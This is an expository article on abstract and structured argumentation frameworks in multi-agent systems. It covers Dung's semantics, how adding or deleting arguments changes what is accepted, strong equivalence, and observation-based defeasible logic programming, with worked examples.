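# Formal argumentation in multi-agent systems whose environment and agents change

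## What is an argumentation framework, and what does it hold fixed?

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a person or program should reason when arguments conflict. Its standard model is the argumentation framework, a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows show which arguments attack which. One can work out from the graph alone which arguments a reasoner can accept together. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs (or programs and people) act and communicate in a shared environment, use these graphs to model disputes between agents with different information and aims. Each graph describes a dispute at one moment, but the agents keep observing, talking and changing their minds.

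The model comes from Phan Minh Dung's 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung started from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and illustrated it with an example. Two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his own. The second makes the same charge in return, since neither government recognises the other. The first then says that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify withholding recognition. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won, and Dung wanted to explain why mathematically.

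Dung also had the technical aim of relating his theory to nonmonotonic logics, in which a conclusion can be withdrawn when new information arrives. For example, one might conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. AI researchers had devised many such logics by the 1990s, and Dung showed that several of them, along with logic programming (programming with logical rules), are special cases of his theory. Calling the theory static can therefore be misleading, since it grew out of the study of reasoning that responds to new information.

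### Arguments and attacks

An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R). A is a set of arguments, and R is a set of ordered pairs of arguments; if (x, y) is in R, then x attacks y. The framework includes nothing else about an argument, such as its text, author, date or strength, so arguments differ only in which arguments they attack and which attack them.

Suppose a driver is choosing a route and three arguments are on the table:

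- a: take the bridge, because it is the shortest route.
- b: the bridge is reported closed.
- c: the report is out of date.

Argument b attacks a, and c attacks b. Formally, A = {a, b, c} and R = {(b, a), (c, b)}, which can be drawn as c → b → a.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S *defends* an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. Dung calls such an x "acceptable with respect to" S. Every set, including the empty set, defends an argument that has no attackers. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

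The bridge dispute has three arguments and therefore eight possible sets. Five are conflict-free: the empty set ∅, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. {a} is not admissible because it contains no argument that attacks b, and {b} is not admissible because it contains no argument that attacks c. The admissible sets are therefore ∅, {c} and {a, c}.

Admissibility is a weak requirement. The empty set always meets it, so a reasoner who accepts nothing satisfies it. So does one who accepts c but not a, even though c attacks the only argument against a. Choosing among the admissible sets requires stricter rules.

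### Four semantics

A rule that picks out sets of arguments in any framework is a *semantics*, and the sets it picks out are its *extensions*. Dung defined four:

- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that lies inside no larger admissible set. Every framework has at least one.
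- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

One can compute the grounded extension step by step. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set and apply F until the result stops changing:

1. F(∅) = {c}. Nothing attacks c. Both a and b have attackers, and the empty set attacks nobody.
2. F({c}) = {a, c}. Since c attacks b, and b is the only attacker of a, the set {c} defends a. Nothing answers c's attack on b.
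3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. The result repeats, so the procedure halts.

The grounded extension is {a, c}, and the driver takes the bridge. In a finite framework the procedure always ends, because a larger set defends at least everything that a smaller one defends, so each round either adds an argument or is the last. Accepted arguments are guaranteed to stay accepted only while the graph is fixed. With a and b alone, the grounded extension is {b}, and adding c means that a is accepted and b no longer is.

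Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe the same calculation with labels. One labels every unattacked argument "in", labels whatever those arguments attack "out", and repeats the process on what remains. Any argument left unlabelled at the end is "undecided". Yu, van der Torre and Markovich, in *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, compare the labels to a gunfight in which a fighter stays alive exactly when all the attackers are dead, and dies when at least one attacker lives. In the bridge dispute, c and a are "in" and b is "out". The "undecided" label distinguishes arguments on which the reasoner has no verdict from arguments that have lost, which a list of accepted arguments does not do.

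In the bridge example, the driver accepts the same arguments under all four semantics. Dung proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks (an argument, its attacker, the attacker's attacker, and so on without end) has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite graph, such a chain requires a cycle, and c → b → a has none.

Different semantics can give different extensions once attacks form a cycle, and two arguments that attack each other are enough. Dung used a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. Let p be "Nixon is no pacifist, since he is a Republican" and q be "Nixon is a pacifist, since he is a Quaker". Each attacks the other, and each can defend itself, so ∅, {p} and {q} are all admissible. All three are also complete. The grounded extension is the smallest of them, ∅, which corresponds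 to a cautious reasoner withholding judgement. The preferred extensions are {p} and {q}, one for each side, and both are stable because each attacks the one argument it leaves out.

| Semantics | Bridge: c → b → a | Mutual attack: p ⇄ q | Cycle of three: x → y → z → x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | {a, c} | ∅, {p}, {q} | ∅ |
| Grounded | {a, c} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Preferred | {a, c} | {p}, {q} | ∅ |
| Stable | {a, c} | {p}, {q} | no extension |

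The last column shows why Dung did not rely only on stable semantics. In a cycle of three, each argument attacks the only argument that could defend it. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, and it cannot be stable because it attacks nothing. The entry "∅" means that the answer is to accept nothing, while "no extension" means that there is no answer.

An argumentation framework can represent a situation correctly and still have no stable extension. Dung showed this with a matchmaking problem, in reply to the many logic programmers at the time who took the lack of a stable solution as a sign of a bug in the knowledge base. Of five people looking for partners, two love each other. Among the other three, the first loves the second, the second loves the third, and the third loves the first. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if someone belongs to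 both and prefers their partner in the first. The only preferred extension contains just the two who love each other as a couple, and no stable extension exists. An agent in a changing environment may encounter a cycle like this at any time, so if it relies on stable semantics, it needs a plan for when there is no stable extension.

### Accepting one argument

A semantics returns sets of arguments, but the driver needs to know whether to accept a single argument about the bridge. A reasoner accepts an argument *credulously* if it belongs to at least one extension, and *sceptically* if it belongs to every extension. Under preferred semantics, a reasoner accepts both Nixon arguments credulously and neither sceptically. Two arguments can therefore each be credulously accepted even though no one could hold them together.

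An argument can belong to every preferred extension, and so pass the sceptical test under preferred semantics, without belonging to the grounded extension. Baroni and colleagues analyse a four-argument graph in which this happens, which can be illustrated with a river crossing. One fresh report says the bridge is shut for repairs and denies any flood; another says it is shut by a flood and denies any repairs. The two reports attack each other, and both attack an old timetable that lists the bridge as open. The timetable in turn attacks the argument "take the tunnel". There are two preferred extensions, one for each report, and "take the tunnel" belongs to both. The grounded extension is empty because every argument in the graph has an attacker, which leaves no unattacked argument from which to start building it. A driver who only needs a route can reasonably act on the tunnel argument, but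 the sceptical test does not help someone who must also state and defend the reason for the closure.

The sceptical test also gives an awkward result when a framework has no stable extension, because every argument then trivially belongs to "every" stable extension. Baroni and colleagues therefore apply both tests only where at least one extension exists.

### Where the graph comes from

Structured argumentation derives the arguments and attacks, which so far have been given, from a knowledge base of facts, premises and rules. Baroni and colleagues divide the work into three steps: construct the arguments and attacks, apply a semantics to the graph, and read off the conclusions of the accepted arguments. In assumption-based argumentation, as Toni (2014) explains in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, an argument is a deduction from rules and assumptions, and it attacks any argument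 that relies on an assumption whose contrary it proves. In the bridge dispute, let "the bridge is open" and "the report is current" be assumptions, with "the bridge is closed" and "the report is out of date" as their contraries. A rule that recommends the shortest open route yields a. A rule that trusts current reports yields b, and a rule about old dates, which needs no assumption, yields c. By the definition of attack, b then attacks a, and c attacks b. (The full graph has more than these three nodes, because the method also produces a small argument for each fact and assumption.) ASPIC+, the main system that Modgil and Prakken review in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, has both strict rules and defeasible ones, which admit exceptions, and uses preferences between arguments to settle conflicts. Defeasible logic programming (DeLP) also builds arguments from rules, but Baroni and colleagues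 point out that it assesses acceptance by a method other than Dung's, so theorems about extensions do not automatically apply to it.

### Why multi-agent researchers took it up

One advantage is that the same calculation works for disputes about unrelated subjects. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, compares debates about vegetarianism, vaccination and medical treatment. In the medical debate, the first argument favours a drug because the guidelines prescribe it, and the second favours a newer drug because of a recent trial. The third is that the trial had too little evidence behind it, and the fourth is that other experts found the evidence sufficient. The first two arguments attack each other, the last two attack each other, and the third also attacks the second.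 The other two debates have the same graph, and therefore the same three stable extensions. An agent designer can write the evaluation once and leave the subject matter to whoever supplies the arguments.

The other attraction of argumentation is that agents who disagree can exchange their reasons. Yu and colleagues use a scene from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can rescue either a detective or a girl from a river. The detective wants the girl saved because he believes she has longer to live. In their version, the robot knows that she has a terminal disease. The two would be stuck if they compared only their conclusions, but comparing arguments shows that their conflict of belief rests on a fact the detective lacked, and a joint decision becomes possible.

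Much of the research on dialogue between agents uses a classification by the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, which Yu and colleagues reproduce. A *persuasion* dialogue begins with a conflict of opinions, and each party tries to convince the other. *Negotiation* begins with a conflict of interests, and the parties look for a settlement that both can accept. In *deliberation*, they face a practical choice and must coordinate their goals and actions. The classification also includes dialogues in which the parties test a hypothesis together, ask for information, or quarrel. Arguments are useful in all of them. In a negotiation, for example, an agent that gives a reason for refusing an offer tells its partner much more than one that only refuses, and the partner may be able to remove that reason.

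Agents who argue in this way need not end up with the same beliefs. The retrospective distinguishes acceptance from belief. For example, a person may think a supreme court's decision is wrong and still accept it. Acceptance may be enough for a group that has to act together.

But argumentation between agents involves things that the pair (A, R) leaves out. Yu and colleagues observe that each agent in a dialogue has its own knowledge base, which changes as the agent learns from the others, and that agents do not reveal everything at the start. They may also withhold arguments for strategic reasons. Mailly (2024) gives an example in *Current Trends in Argumentation Dynamics*. John proposes a restaurant, and Yoko objects that its online ratings are bad. John answers that the ratings are old and the restaurant has a new chef, and adds that the other restaurants in the street are closed. The framework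 consists of four arguments and three attacks, with no representation of John or Yoko, and its only extension contains every argument except Yoko's objection.

### What the basic theory holds fixed

Shortly after defining the pair, Dung remarks that from then on he refers to "an arbitrary but fixed argumentation framework". Because the framework is arbitrary, the definitions apply to any graph. An agent can therefore redraw its graph after a change and run the calculation again without getting wrong answers. But the framework is also fixed, and the basic theory does not cover the change itself. None of its definitions connects the old graph with the new one or specifies how the agent should get from one to the other.

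Four things stay fixed during an evaluation: the arguments, the attacks, the participants and the standard of evaluation.

The set of arguments, A, can change. While John and Yoko are putting on their coats, a friend texts that the restaurant's kitchen closes at eight, which adds an argument to A. If Yoko notices that the bad ratings belong to another restaurant of the same name and withdraws her objection, A loses an argument.

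**The attacks.** A tenant argues that she may keep her dog because it is an assistance animal, and her landlord argues that the lease forbids dogs. As long as the law lets the lease prevail, his argument attacks hers and hers has no force against his. Then a new statute gives assistance animals priority over such clauses. Both arguments read as they did before, but the arrow between them now points the other way. (The abstract theory lets arrows change while the nodes stay the same, which is a real assumption when one set of rules generates both.)

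**The participants.** The framework does not record who holds an argument. If neighbours are deciding whether to fell an old tree, and the only one who knows about trees argues that it is sound and then goes home, the framework keeps her argument and cannot show that she has left. This matters if the group thinks an argument's standing depends on who holds it. Yu and colleagues describe an extension of Dung's framework that links each argument to the agents who hold it, and one version of defence in which an agent's argument can be defended only by arguments from the same agent. Suppose this version is applied to the bridge example with the same attack graph, and that the driver holds a and a passenger holds c. The passenger's c then no longer defends the driver's a, so {a, c} is no longer admissible. If the driver checks the date on the report and adopts c as her own, c defends a again.

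**The standard of evaluation.** Whether an argument is accepted can depend on the standard applied, even when the arguments and attacks stay the same. Suppose friends planning a picnic have two forecasts, one for sun and one for storms, and each forecaster disputes the other's data. Credulous acceptance, which requires only one defensible case for sun, is enough for a picnic because the worst outcome is getting wet. If the friends decide to take a small boat out to sea instead, they will want sceptical acceptance, and the case for sun fails because the case for storms is also defensible. Law has many such differences in standard. Carneades, a computer model of legal and practical argument that Yu and colleagues discuss, represents them as explicit proof standards. The weakest, "scintilla of evidence", requires one defensible argument for a statement. "Dialectical validity" also requires that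 no argument against the statement be defensible.

Dung's definitions allow all of these changes, but someone else has to notice the change and supply the new framework or choose the new standard. Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that abstract argumentation covers one specific aspect of argument-based reasoning, and they consider it an oversimplification to treat it as a self-sufficient tool. Mailly divides the study of change in argumentation into two problems. In the first, arguments or attacks are added or removed, and the task is to find the new verdicts, preferably without recomputing everything. In the second, someone wants a particular verdict and looks for changes to the framework that would produce it. Most of that work alters A and R, though Mailly and Sylvie Doutre have also proposed changing the semantics to reach the desired verdict.

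## How much can one new argument change what is accepted?

One new argument can overturn every verdict in a framework. In the bridge dispute, the driver accepts a (take the bridge) and c (the report of the closure is out of date). Suppose c rests on pictures from a drone that saw traffic on the bridge after the report came out. A passenger then attacks c with argument d, "the drone that saw traffic has a faulty camera", and the graph becomes d → c → b → a. Nothing attacks d, so the driver accepts it and rejects c. Since c was the only attacker of b, the driver now accepts b, the report of the closure, and rejects a. The accepted set changes from {a, c} to {d, b}. All four semantics give this result because the graph has no cycle.

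Argument d attacks only c, yet a, b and c all change status. The same can happen in a longer chain. If each of a thousand arguments attacks the next, a reasoner accepts the first, the third, the fifth and so on. Adding one argument that attacks the first makes the reasoner reject those 500 and accept the other 500.

Classical logic, by contrast, is *monotonic*, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more premises (Baumann, 2020, *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics*). Argumentation is nonmonotonic, like the reasoning about Tweety, because acceptance depends partly on what is missing from the graph. The driver accepted c because nothing attacked it, but a new argument can attack it. The driver was still right to accept c at first, since {a, c} was the correct answer for the three-argument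 graph.

### Kinds of addition and removal

How far a change spreads depends on where the new arrows go. Starting from a framework (A, R), an *expansion* adds a set of arguments B, a set of attacks S, or both, which gives (A ∪ B, R ∪ S). Nothing old disappears. Baumann distinguishes four special kinds:

- In a *normal* expansion, every new attack involves at least one new argument.
- A *strong* expansion is a normal one in which no old argument attacks a new one.
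- A *weak* expansion is a normal one in which no new argument attacks an old one.
- A *local* expansion adds attacks between old arguments and no new arguments.

Adding d to the bridge dispute is a strong expansion. If the drone's operator insists that the pictures prove the camera works, then c also attacks d, and the expansion is still normal but neither strong nor weak.

Removals are classified in the same way. A *normal deletion* removes arguments, together with every attack to or from them. A *local deletion* removes only attacks, and a *deletion* in general may do both. An *update* may combine deletions with additions. The new statute in the tenant's dispute over her dog was an update, since it replaced one attack with its reverse. Baumann notes that nobody had defined strong or weak deletions, though one could do so by reversing the corresponding expansions. He wanted to find situations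 in which they naturally occur before defining them.

*Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021) gives practical examples of these kinds of change. A debater who rebuts an opponent typically makes a strong expansion. If a program builds its arguments from a knowledge base, adding information produces a normal expansion, and deleting information produces a normal deletion. A designer who adopts a broader definition of attack but keeps the same arguments produces a local expansion.

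### Seven effects on the extensions

These definitions describe changes to the graph. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) classifies how such changes affect the extensions. It considers four elementary operations: adding or removing an attack, and adding or removing an argument together with its attacks. It names seven possible effects. The examples below use preferred semantics, and z is a new argument.

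| Effect | What happens to the extensions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | They stay the same | b → a; add b → z. {b} remains |
| Expansive | Their number stays the same, and each new one strictly contains an old one | b → a; add a → z. {b} becomes {b, z} |
| Altering | Their number stays the same, and some old one lies inside no new one | b → a; add z → b. {b} becomes {a, z} |
| Decisive | Exactly one non-empty extension replaces several, none, or only ∅ | p ⇄ q; add z → p. {p}, {q} become {q, z} |
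| Restrictive | There are fewer, but at least two | p, q and r all attack one another; add z → p. {p}, {q}, {r} become {q, z}, {r, z} |
| Questioning | There are more than before, and at least two | p ⇄ q; z and each of them attack each other. {p}, {q} become {p}, {q}, {z} |
| Destructive | There was a non-empty extension, and now there is none or only ∅ | b → a; add a → z → b. {b} becomes ∅ |

The effect of a new argument depends on the semantics as well as the graph. If nothing attacks argument d, adding it to the bridge dispute has an altering effect. If c attacks d back, the effect is questioning under preferred semantics, which gives two extensions, {a, c} and {d, b}. Under grounded semantics the same addition is destructive, because every argument now has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. An objection can therefore leave a driver who reasons cautiously with no accepted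 conclusions, even when someone has already answered it with a counter-attack.

Doutre and Mailly (2018), in *Constraints and changes*, describe the classification as exhaustive, but it misses at least one case. If p and q attack each other and we add an argument z that only p attacks, the preferred extensions change from {p} and {q} to {p} and {q, z}. This effect is not conservative, because one extension has changed. It is not expansive, because {p} has gained nothing, or altering, because each old extension is contained in a new one. The other four effects do not apply either. A program that sorts incoming changes by their effect would need an eighth label for this case.

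Cayrol and colleagues also looked for conditions that predict the effect of an addition without recomputing the extensions. One of their results applies when the grounded extension E is not empty and a new argument z attacks none of its members. If E does not defend z, the grounded extension does not change. If E defends z, the new grounded extension consists of E, z and any arguments that z then helps defend. The members of E remain accepted in both cases because they defend one another against their attackers, and z neither removes those defences nor attacks any member.

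For example, suppose the driver hears that the toll office is selling bridge tickets today. This new argument attacks b, the report of the closure, and nothing attacks the new argument. It therefore joins a and c in the accepted set. Argument d fails the condition because it attacks c, which was already in the accepted set.

Their condition for preferred semantics guarantees less. If the new argument z attacks no member of any preferred extension, every old extension is contained in some new one, a property they call *monotony*. However, other extensions may also appear, and an argument may then lose its sceptical acceptance. Suppose p attacks q, q attacks r, and p and r attack each other. The only preferred extension is {p}, because r cannot defend itself against q. If z is added and attacks only q, it defends r, and the preferred extensions become {z, p} and {z, r}. Since p is now accepted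 only credulously, an agent that acts only on sceptical conclusions would have to stop acting on p, even though z does not attack it.

### One self-attacking argument against every stable extension

Under stable semantics, adding one argument can eliminate every extension, even if it neither attacks the existing arguments nor is attacked by them. Suppose a passenger in the car says, "What I am now saying is untrue." Call this argument s. It attacks only itself, so no stable extension can contain it, and no other argument attacks it, so no stable extension can leave it out. The bridge dispute had the stable extension {a, c} and now has none. Adding s to any other framework would also leave it without a stable extension. Under the other three semantics, the driver still accepts {a, c} and leaves s undecided.

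Cayrol and colleagues rule this case out, because their definition of adding an argument does not allow the new argument to attack itself. A longer odd cycle can also leave a framework without a stable extension, as in their destructive example in the table, where the new argument closes a cycle of three. Baumann and colleagues point out that a finite framework with no odd cycle always has at least one stable extension, and a self-attack counts as an odd cycle of length one. Baumann and Ulbricht (2021), in *On Cycles, Attackers and Supporters*, stress that the framework must be finite, since an infinite one can lack both cycles and stable extensions.

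An odd cycle does not always eliminate the stable extension, which returns if the driver accepts an argument that attacks s. But in an open system, where any agent may post arguments, the others would have to answer every self-attacking argument or lose all their stable verdicts.

### When old extensions survive

The trouble with s is that an argument with no effect on a, b or c can still decide their fate. A principle called *directionality* forbids this. Call a set of arguments *unattacked* if no argument outside the set attacks one inside it. A semantics satisfies directionality if evaluating an unattacked set on its own always gives the same result as evaluating the whole graph and then looking only at that set. In symbols, if U is an unattacked set in a framework G, G|U is the part of G inside U, and σ(G) is the collection of G's extensions under the semantics σ, then

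σ(G|U) = {E ∩ U : E ∈ σ(G)}.

Grounded, complete and preferred semantics satisfy this principle, and stable semantics does not.

Under any semantics that satisfies directionality, a weak expansion preserves every old extension inside a new one. To prove this, let G be a weak expansion of F, and let A be the set of arguments in F.

1. No new argument attacks an old one, so A is an unattacked set in G.
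2. The expansion is normal, so it adds no attacks between old arguments, and the part of G inside A is exactly F.
3. By directionality, the extensions of F are therefore the sets E ∩ A, where E is an extension of G.
4. Each old extension is thus the old part of some new extension, and so lies inside it.

The third step also works in reverse. Removing the new arguments from any new extension leaves an old extension, so no new combination of old arguments becomes acceptable. Every old argument therefore keeps its credulous and sceptical status. The number of extensions can still grow, though. If two new arguments attack each other and nothing else, the single preferred extension {a, c} becomes two, each containing a, c and one of the new arguments. When only one argument is added and it does not attack itself, Cayrol and colleagues showed that the number of preferred extensions stays the same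 and that the new argument joins exactly those extensions that defend it.

In the original bridge dispute, suppose the driver adds the argument "we shall arrive by noon". The report that the bridge is closed attacks this argument, which itself attacks nothing. Because c attacks the report, the accepted set grows from {a, c} to include the new argument. If c did not defend the new argument, the driver would reject it and still accept a and c. An agent can therefore derive plans and predictions from its conclusions without reconsidering them, as long as the plans and predictions do not attack the arguments they came from.

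People in debates rarely add arguments of this kind. They usually speak up to object, and an objection attacks an old argument. Baumann and colleagues therefore describe weak expansions as "more an academic exercise than a task with practical relevance" for real argumentation, although they are useful to programs that reuse earlier results. Strong expansions, like the one that adds d, are much more typical of a debate. Cayrol and colleagues proved that a new argument with no attackers belongs to the grounded extension and to every preferred extension, a property they call *priority to recency*. This matches Dung's saying about the last word, but it also means that d is accepted, however weak the evidence about the camera, until someone produces an argument against it.

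Baumann and Ulbricht offer a more useful guide for debates, based on the number of arrows between the new argument and an old one. If every path from the new argument to the old one has an odd number of arrows, the new argument can only harm the old one, so it cannot turn rejection into credulous acceptance. If every path has an even number, the new argument can only help, so an old argument that was credulously accepted stays so. The new argument d is one arrow away from c, two from b and three from a. The driver therefore knows without calculating that adding d may make c and a lose their acceptance, but b cannot lose its acceptance. If no path leads from the new argument to an old one, both results apply and the old argument's status cannot change. If both odd and even paths lead to it, neither result applies.

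These results hold for grounded, complete and preferred semantics but not for stable semantics. Cayrol and colleagues had already published the grounded version of the result about helpful new arguments, with a proof that relied on a natural but false assumption about how paths combine. Baumann and Ulbricht found the error and gave a new proof, so the result still holds.

### When one framework can replace another

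Besides comparing a framework before and after a change, an agent may need to compare two frameworks that will both go through the same change. For example, it may want to simplify its graph to save memory, or check whether a partner sees the dispute in the same way. Comparing the sets accepted now is not enough, because two frameworks with the same accepted sets can differ after the change.

Let F contain two arguments, x and y, with x attacking y. Let G be the same, except that y also attacks itself. Both frameworks accept {x} under all four semantics. Now add an argument z that attacks x. In F, z defeats x and so defends y, and the accepted set becomes {z, y}. In G, no extension can contain y because it attacks itself, and z does not attack y. G therefore has no stable extension, and its grounded and preferred extensions contain only z. The self-attack changes what is accepted only after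 z defeats x, because until then x defeats y in both frameworks.

*Characterizing Strong Equivalence for Argumentation Frameworks* (Oikarinen and Woltran, 2010) defines a stricter test. Two frameworks F and G are *strongly equivalent* under a semantics if F ∪ H and G ∪ H have the same extensions for every framework H, where the union pools the arguments and attacks of both. The paper shows why this test is needed with two cycles of attacks that run in opposite directions through the same three arguments. Under preferred semantics, a reasoner can accept nothing in either cycle. But if a new argument attacks the same member of both cycles, the reasoner accepts one of the remaining two arguments in the first cycle and the other in the second.

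Oikarinen and Woltran showed that strong equivalence can be tested by comparing two graphs, even though its definition covers infinitely many possible additions. Each framework is first reduced to its *kernel* by removing certain attacks that can never affect the result, and two frameworks are strongly equivalent exactly when their kernels are identical. For stable semantics, the attacks removed are those that a self-attacking argument makes on other arguments. A self-attacking argument cannot belong to a conflict-free set, so its attacks never help such a set attack everything outside it. F and G above have no attacks to remove and differ by one attack, so they are not strongly equivalent.

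Some attacks are redundant. Suppose G also contained an attack from y to x. The stable kernel omits this attack, so it makes no difference under stable semantics, whatever is added later. The kernel for preferred semantics omits it too, because x also attacks y. Under grounded semantics, however, the attack matters immediately. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension shrinks from {x} to the empty set. Whether a simplification is safe therefore depends on the semantics the agent will use.

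Strong equivalence came from logic programming, where it means that two programs have the same solutions whatever rules one adds to both. *On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation* (2026) describes how to use kernels to decide strong equivalence also for frameworks that label each argument with the claim it supports.

Oikarinen and Woltran proved that two frameworks without self-attacks are strongly equivalent only if they are identical, under all four of Dung's semantics and three others. If two agents hold such frameworks that differ by one attack, some set of additions would lead them to different extensions, even if both received the same information and reasoned correctly. Agents that accept the same arguments now may therefore disagree later. Lecture slides from TU Dresden's *Abstract Argumentation* (2015) connect this to negotiation, where strong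 equivalence means that two agents have equivalent views of the world and will keep them as new information arrives.

The theorem shows that a separating addition exists, but not that one is likely. Baumann objects that strong equivalence, which he calls *expansion equivalence*, is often stricter than necessary because one can frequently anticipate what kind of change will occur. He also considers weaker notions, each of which requires the two frameworks to agree only after every expansion of a particular kind (normal, strong, weak or local).

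*Context-free and Context-sensitive Kernels* (Baumann, 2014) reported that normal expansion equivalence coincides with full expansion equivalence, so ruling out new attacks between old arguments makes no more frameworks interchangeable. Strong expansions, which also rule out attacks from old arguments on new ones, do make more frameworks interchangeable under grounded semantics. Suppose that in a framework G, x attacks the self-attacking y, and that a copy of G lacks the attack from x to y. Both have the grounded extension {x}. If a new argument z is added and y attacks it, x defends z in G but not in the copy, so their grounded extensions differ. A strong expansion cannot add that attack on z, so an agent that knows all future additions will be strong can safely remove the attack from x to y.

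Deletions can expose more differences between frameworks than additions can. Suppose two drivers are choosing between a bridge and a ferry, and a notice says that the ferry is not running. The first driver thinks the cases for the bridge and the ferry attack each other. The second thinks only the case for the bridge attacks the other. Both accept the bridge and the notice. If the ferry company withdraws the notice, the first driver has two preferred extensions, one for each route, while the second still accepts only the bridge. Baumann proved that under all nine semantics he considered, including Dung's four, any two different frameworks can be made to have different extensions by deleting some arguments or attacks from both. An agent that expects attacks to be removed as well as added therefore cannot safely drop any attack, even one that no addition could make relevant.

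## How does an agent keep its arguments in step with a changing environment?

When the environment changes, an agent that builds its arguments from a knowledge base can keep its rules, replace the outdated facts, build a new graph and work out the accepted arguments again. If a camera shows the driver that the bridge has reopened, her program removes the fact that argument b depends on, so the new graph does not contain b.

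Let Ψ be the agent's current observations and Δ its rules. The graph depends only on Ψ and Δ, and so do the verdicts once the agent has chosen a semantics. A mistaken observation therefore stops affecting the verdicts as soon as the agent removes it. Two agents with the same rules, semantics and current observations accept the same arguments, even if they made those observations in a different order.

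Rebuilding the graph addresses much of the objection that frameworks are static, but it assumes that the agent has time to rebuild, that its rules are correct, and that it notices when a fact stops being true. The agent also keeps no record of why it changed its mind, because the new graph doesn't record what was in the old one.

### Observations, rules and warrants

In *An Argument-Based Framework to Model an Agent's Beliefs in a Dynamic Environment*, Capobianco, Chesñevar and Simari (2005) turned this approach into a programming language called Observation-based Defeasible Logic Programming (ODeLP). It adapts DeLP, which they considered suitable only for a single agent in a static setting. An ODeLP program consists of observations, such as "Simba is a lion", and defeasible rules, such as "lions usually do not climb trees". The observations cannot include both a fact and its negation.

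When a sensor reports a new fact α, the agent deletes the negation of α, if it was there, and adds α:

Ψ′ = (Ψ \ {∼α}) ∪ {α}

An argument is a set of rules, applied to particular individuals, that derives a conclusion from the observations. It must contain no unnecessary rule and must not lead to a contradiction when combined with the observations. One argument counters another if its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion or one of its intermediate steps. By default, ODeLP prefers the more specific of two arguments, meaning the one that uses more information or reaches its conclusion more directly. A counter-argument that is preferred to the part it contradicts is a *proper* defeater. If neither is preferred, it is a *blocking* defeater. If the contradicted part is preferred, the counter-argument does not defeat the argument.

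To decide whether to believe a conclusion, the agent builds a tree:

1. It puts an argument for the conclusion at the root.
2. Below each argument it places all the arguments that defeat it, and continues until no more apply.
3. It marks the arguments at the ends of the branches as undefeated.
4. Working back to the root, it marks an argument as defeated if at least one argument directly below it is undefeated, and as undefeated otherwise.

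If the root is undefeated, the conclusion is *warranted* and the agent believes it. If neither a statement nor its negation is warranted, the agent is undecided. To prevent fallacies, neither side of a branch may contradict itself, no argument may appear twice in a branch, and a blocking defeater may not answer another blocking defeater. Without the last restriction, a conclusion could be warranted merely because it had more arguments of equal strength.

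Capobianco, Chesñevar and Simari (2007), in *On the construction of Dialectical Databases*, illustrate the method with a lion cub called Simba. The agent has observed that Simba is a lion and a cub. Its rules are that lions are felines, felines climb trees, lions do not, lion cubs do, and sick animals do not. It can build three arguments about whether Simba climbs trees:

- The feline argument: Simba is a lion and so a feline, and felines climb trees.
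- The lion argument: Simba is a lion, and lions do not climb trees.
- The cub argument: Simba is a lion cub, and lion cubs climb trees.

The lion argument defeats the feline argument because it is more direct, and the cub argument defeats the lion argument because it uses more information. Nothing defeats the cub argument. If the feline argument is at the root, the agent marks the cub argument undefeated, the lion argument defeated and the feline argument undefeated. It therefore believes that Simba climbs trees.

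Now the agent observes that Simba is sick. This contradicts no earlier observation, so the agent deletes nothing, but it can build a fourth argument that Simba does not climb trees because he is sick and sick animals do not climb trees. This argument is neither more nor less specific than the feline and cub arguments, so it is a blocking defeater of both. They could only block it in return, which the restriction forbids. Both arguments for climbing are defeated, so the conclusion that Simba climbs trees is no longer warranted.

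By the same rules, the agent now believes that Simba does not climb trees. The lion argument is at the root. The cub argument defeats it, but the sickness argument defeats the cub argument and has no permitted answer, so the lion argument ends up undefeated. Under grounded semantics, the agent would accept none of these arguments. If we draw each blocking defeat as a pair of mutual attacks, every argument in the graph has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

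### Storing arguments before they are needed

Building arguments and trees takes time, and an agent in a changing environment may have to do it often. Capobianco and colleagues therefore give the agent a *dialectical database*, which it builds before it starts work. The database stores *potential arguments*, which are patterns such as "X is a lion, so X does not climb trees", and records which patterns can defeat which. It depends only on the rules, so new observations never make it outdated.

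When the agent receives a question, it looks up a pattern whose conclusion matches the question, fills in the name and checks whether the current observations support the result. It then looks up the recorded defeaters and checks them in the same way. Many will be inactive, and some pairs of patterns can never be active together because the observations they need contradict each other.

Capobianco and colleagues give the example of a company deciding whether to hire Susan, who has asked for a high salary. The company's rules are to reject applicants who want a high salary, unless they have good references, and to hire applicants who do not want one. The database contains a pattern for rejecting her and two possible defeaters, one based on good references and one based on a modest salary. The observations support neither defeater, so the agent believes that the company should not hire her.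 Susan then lowers her demand, and the observation that she does not want a high salary replaces the observation that she does. The agent can no longer build the argument for rejecting her and now believes that the company should hire her, although the database has not changed.

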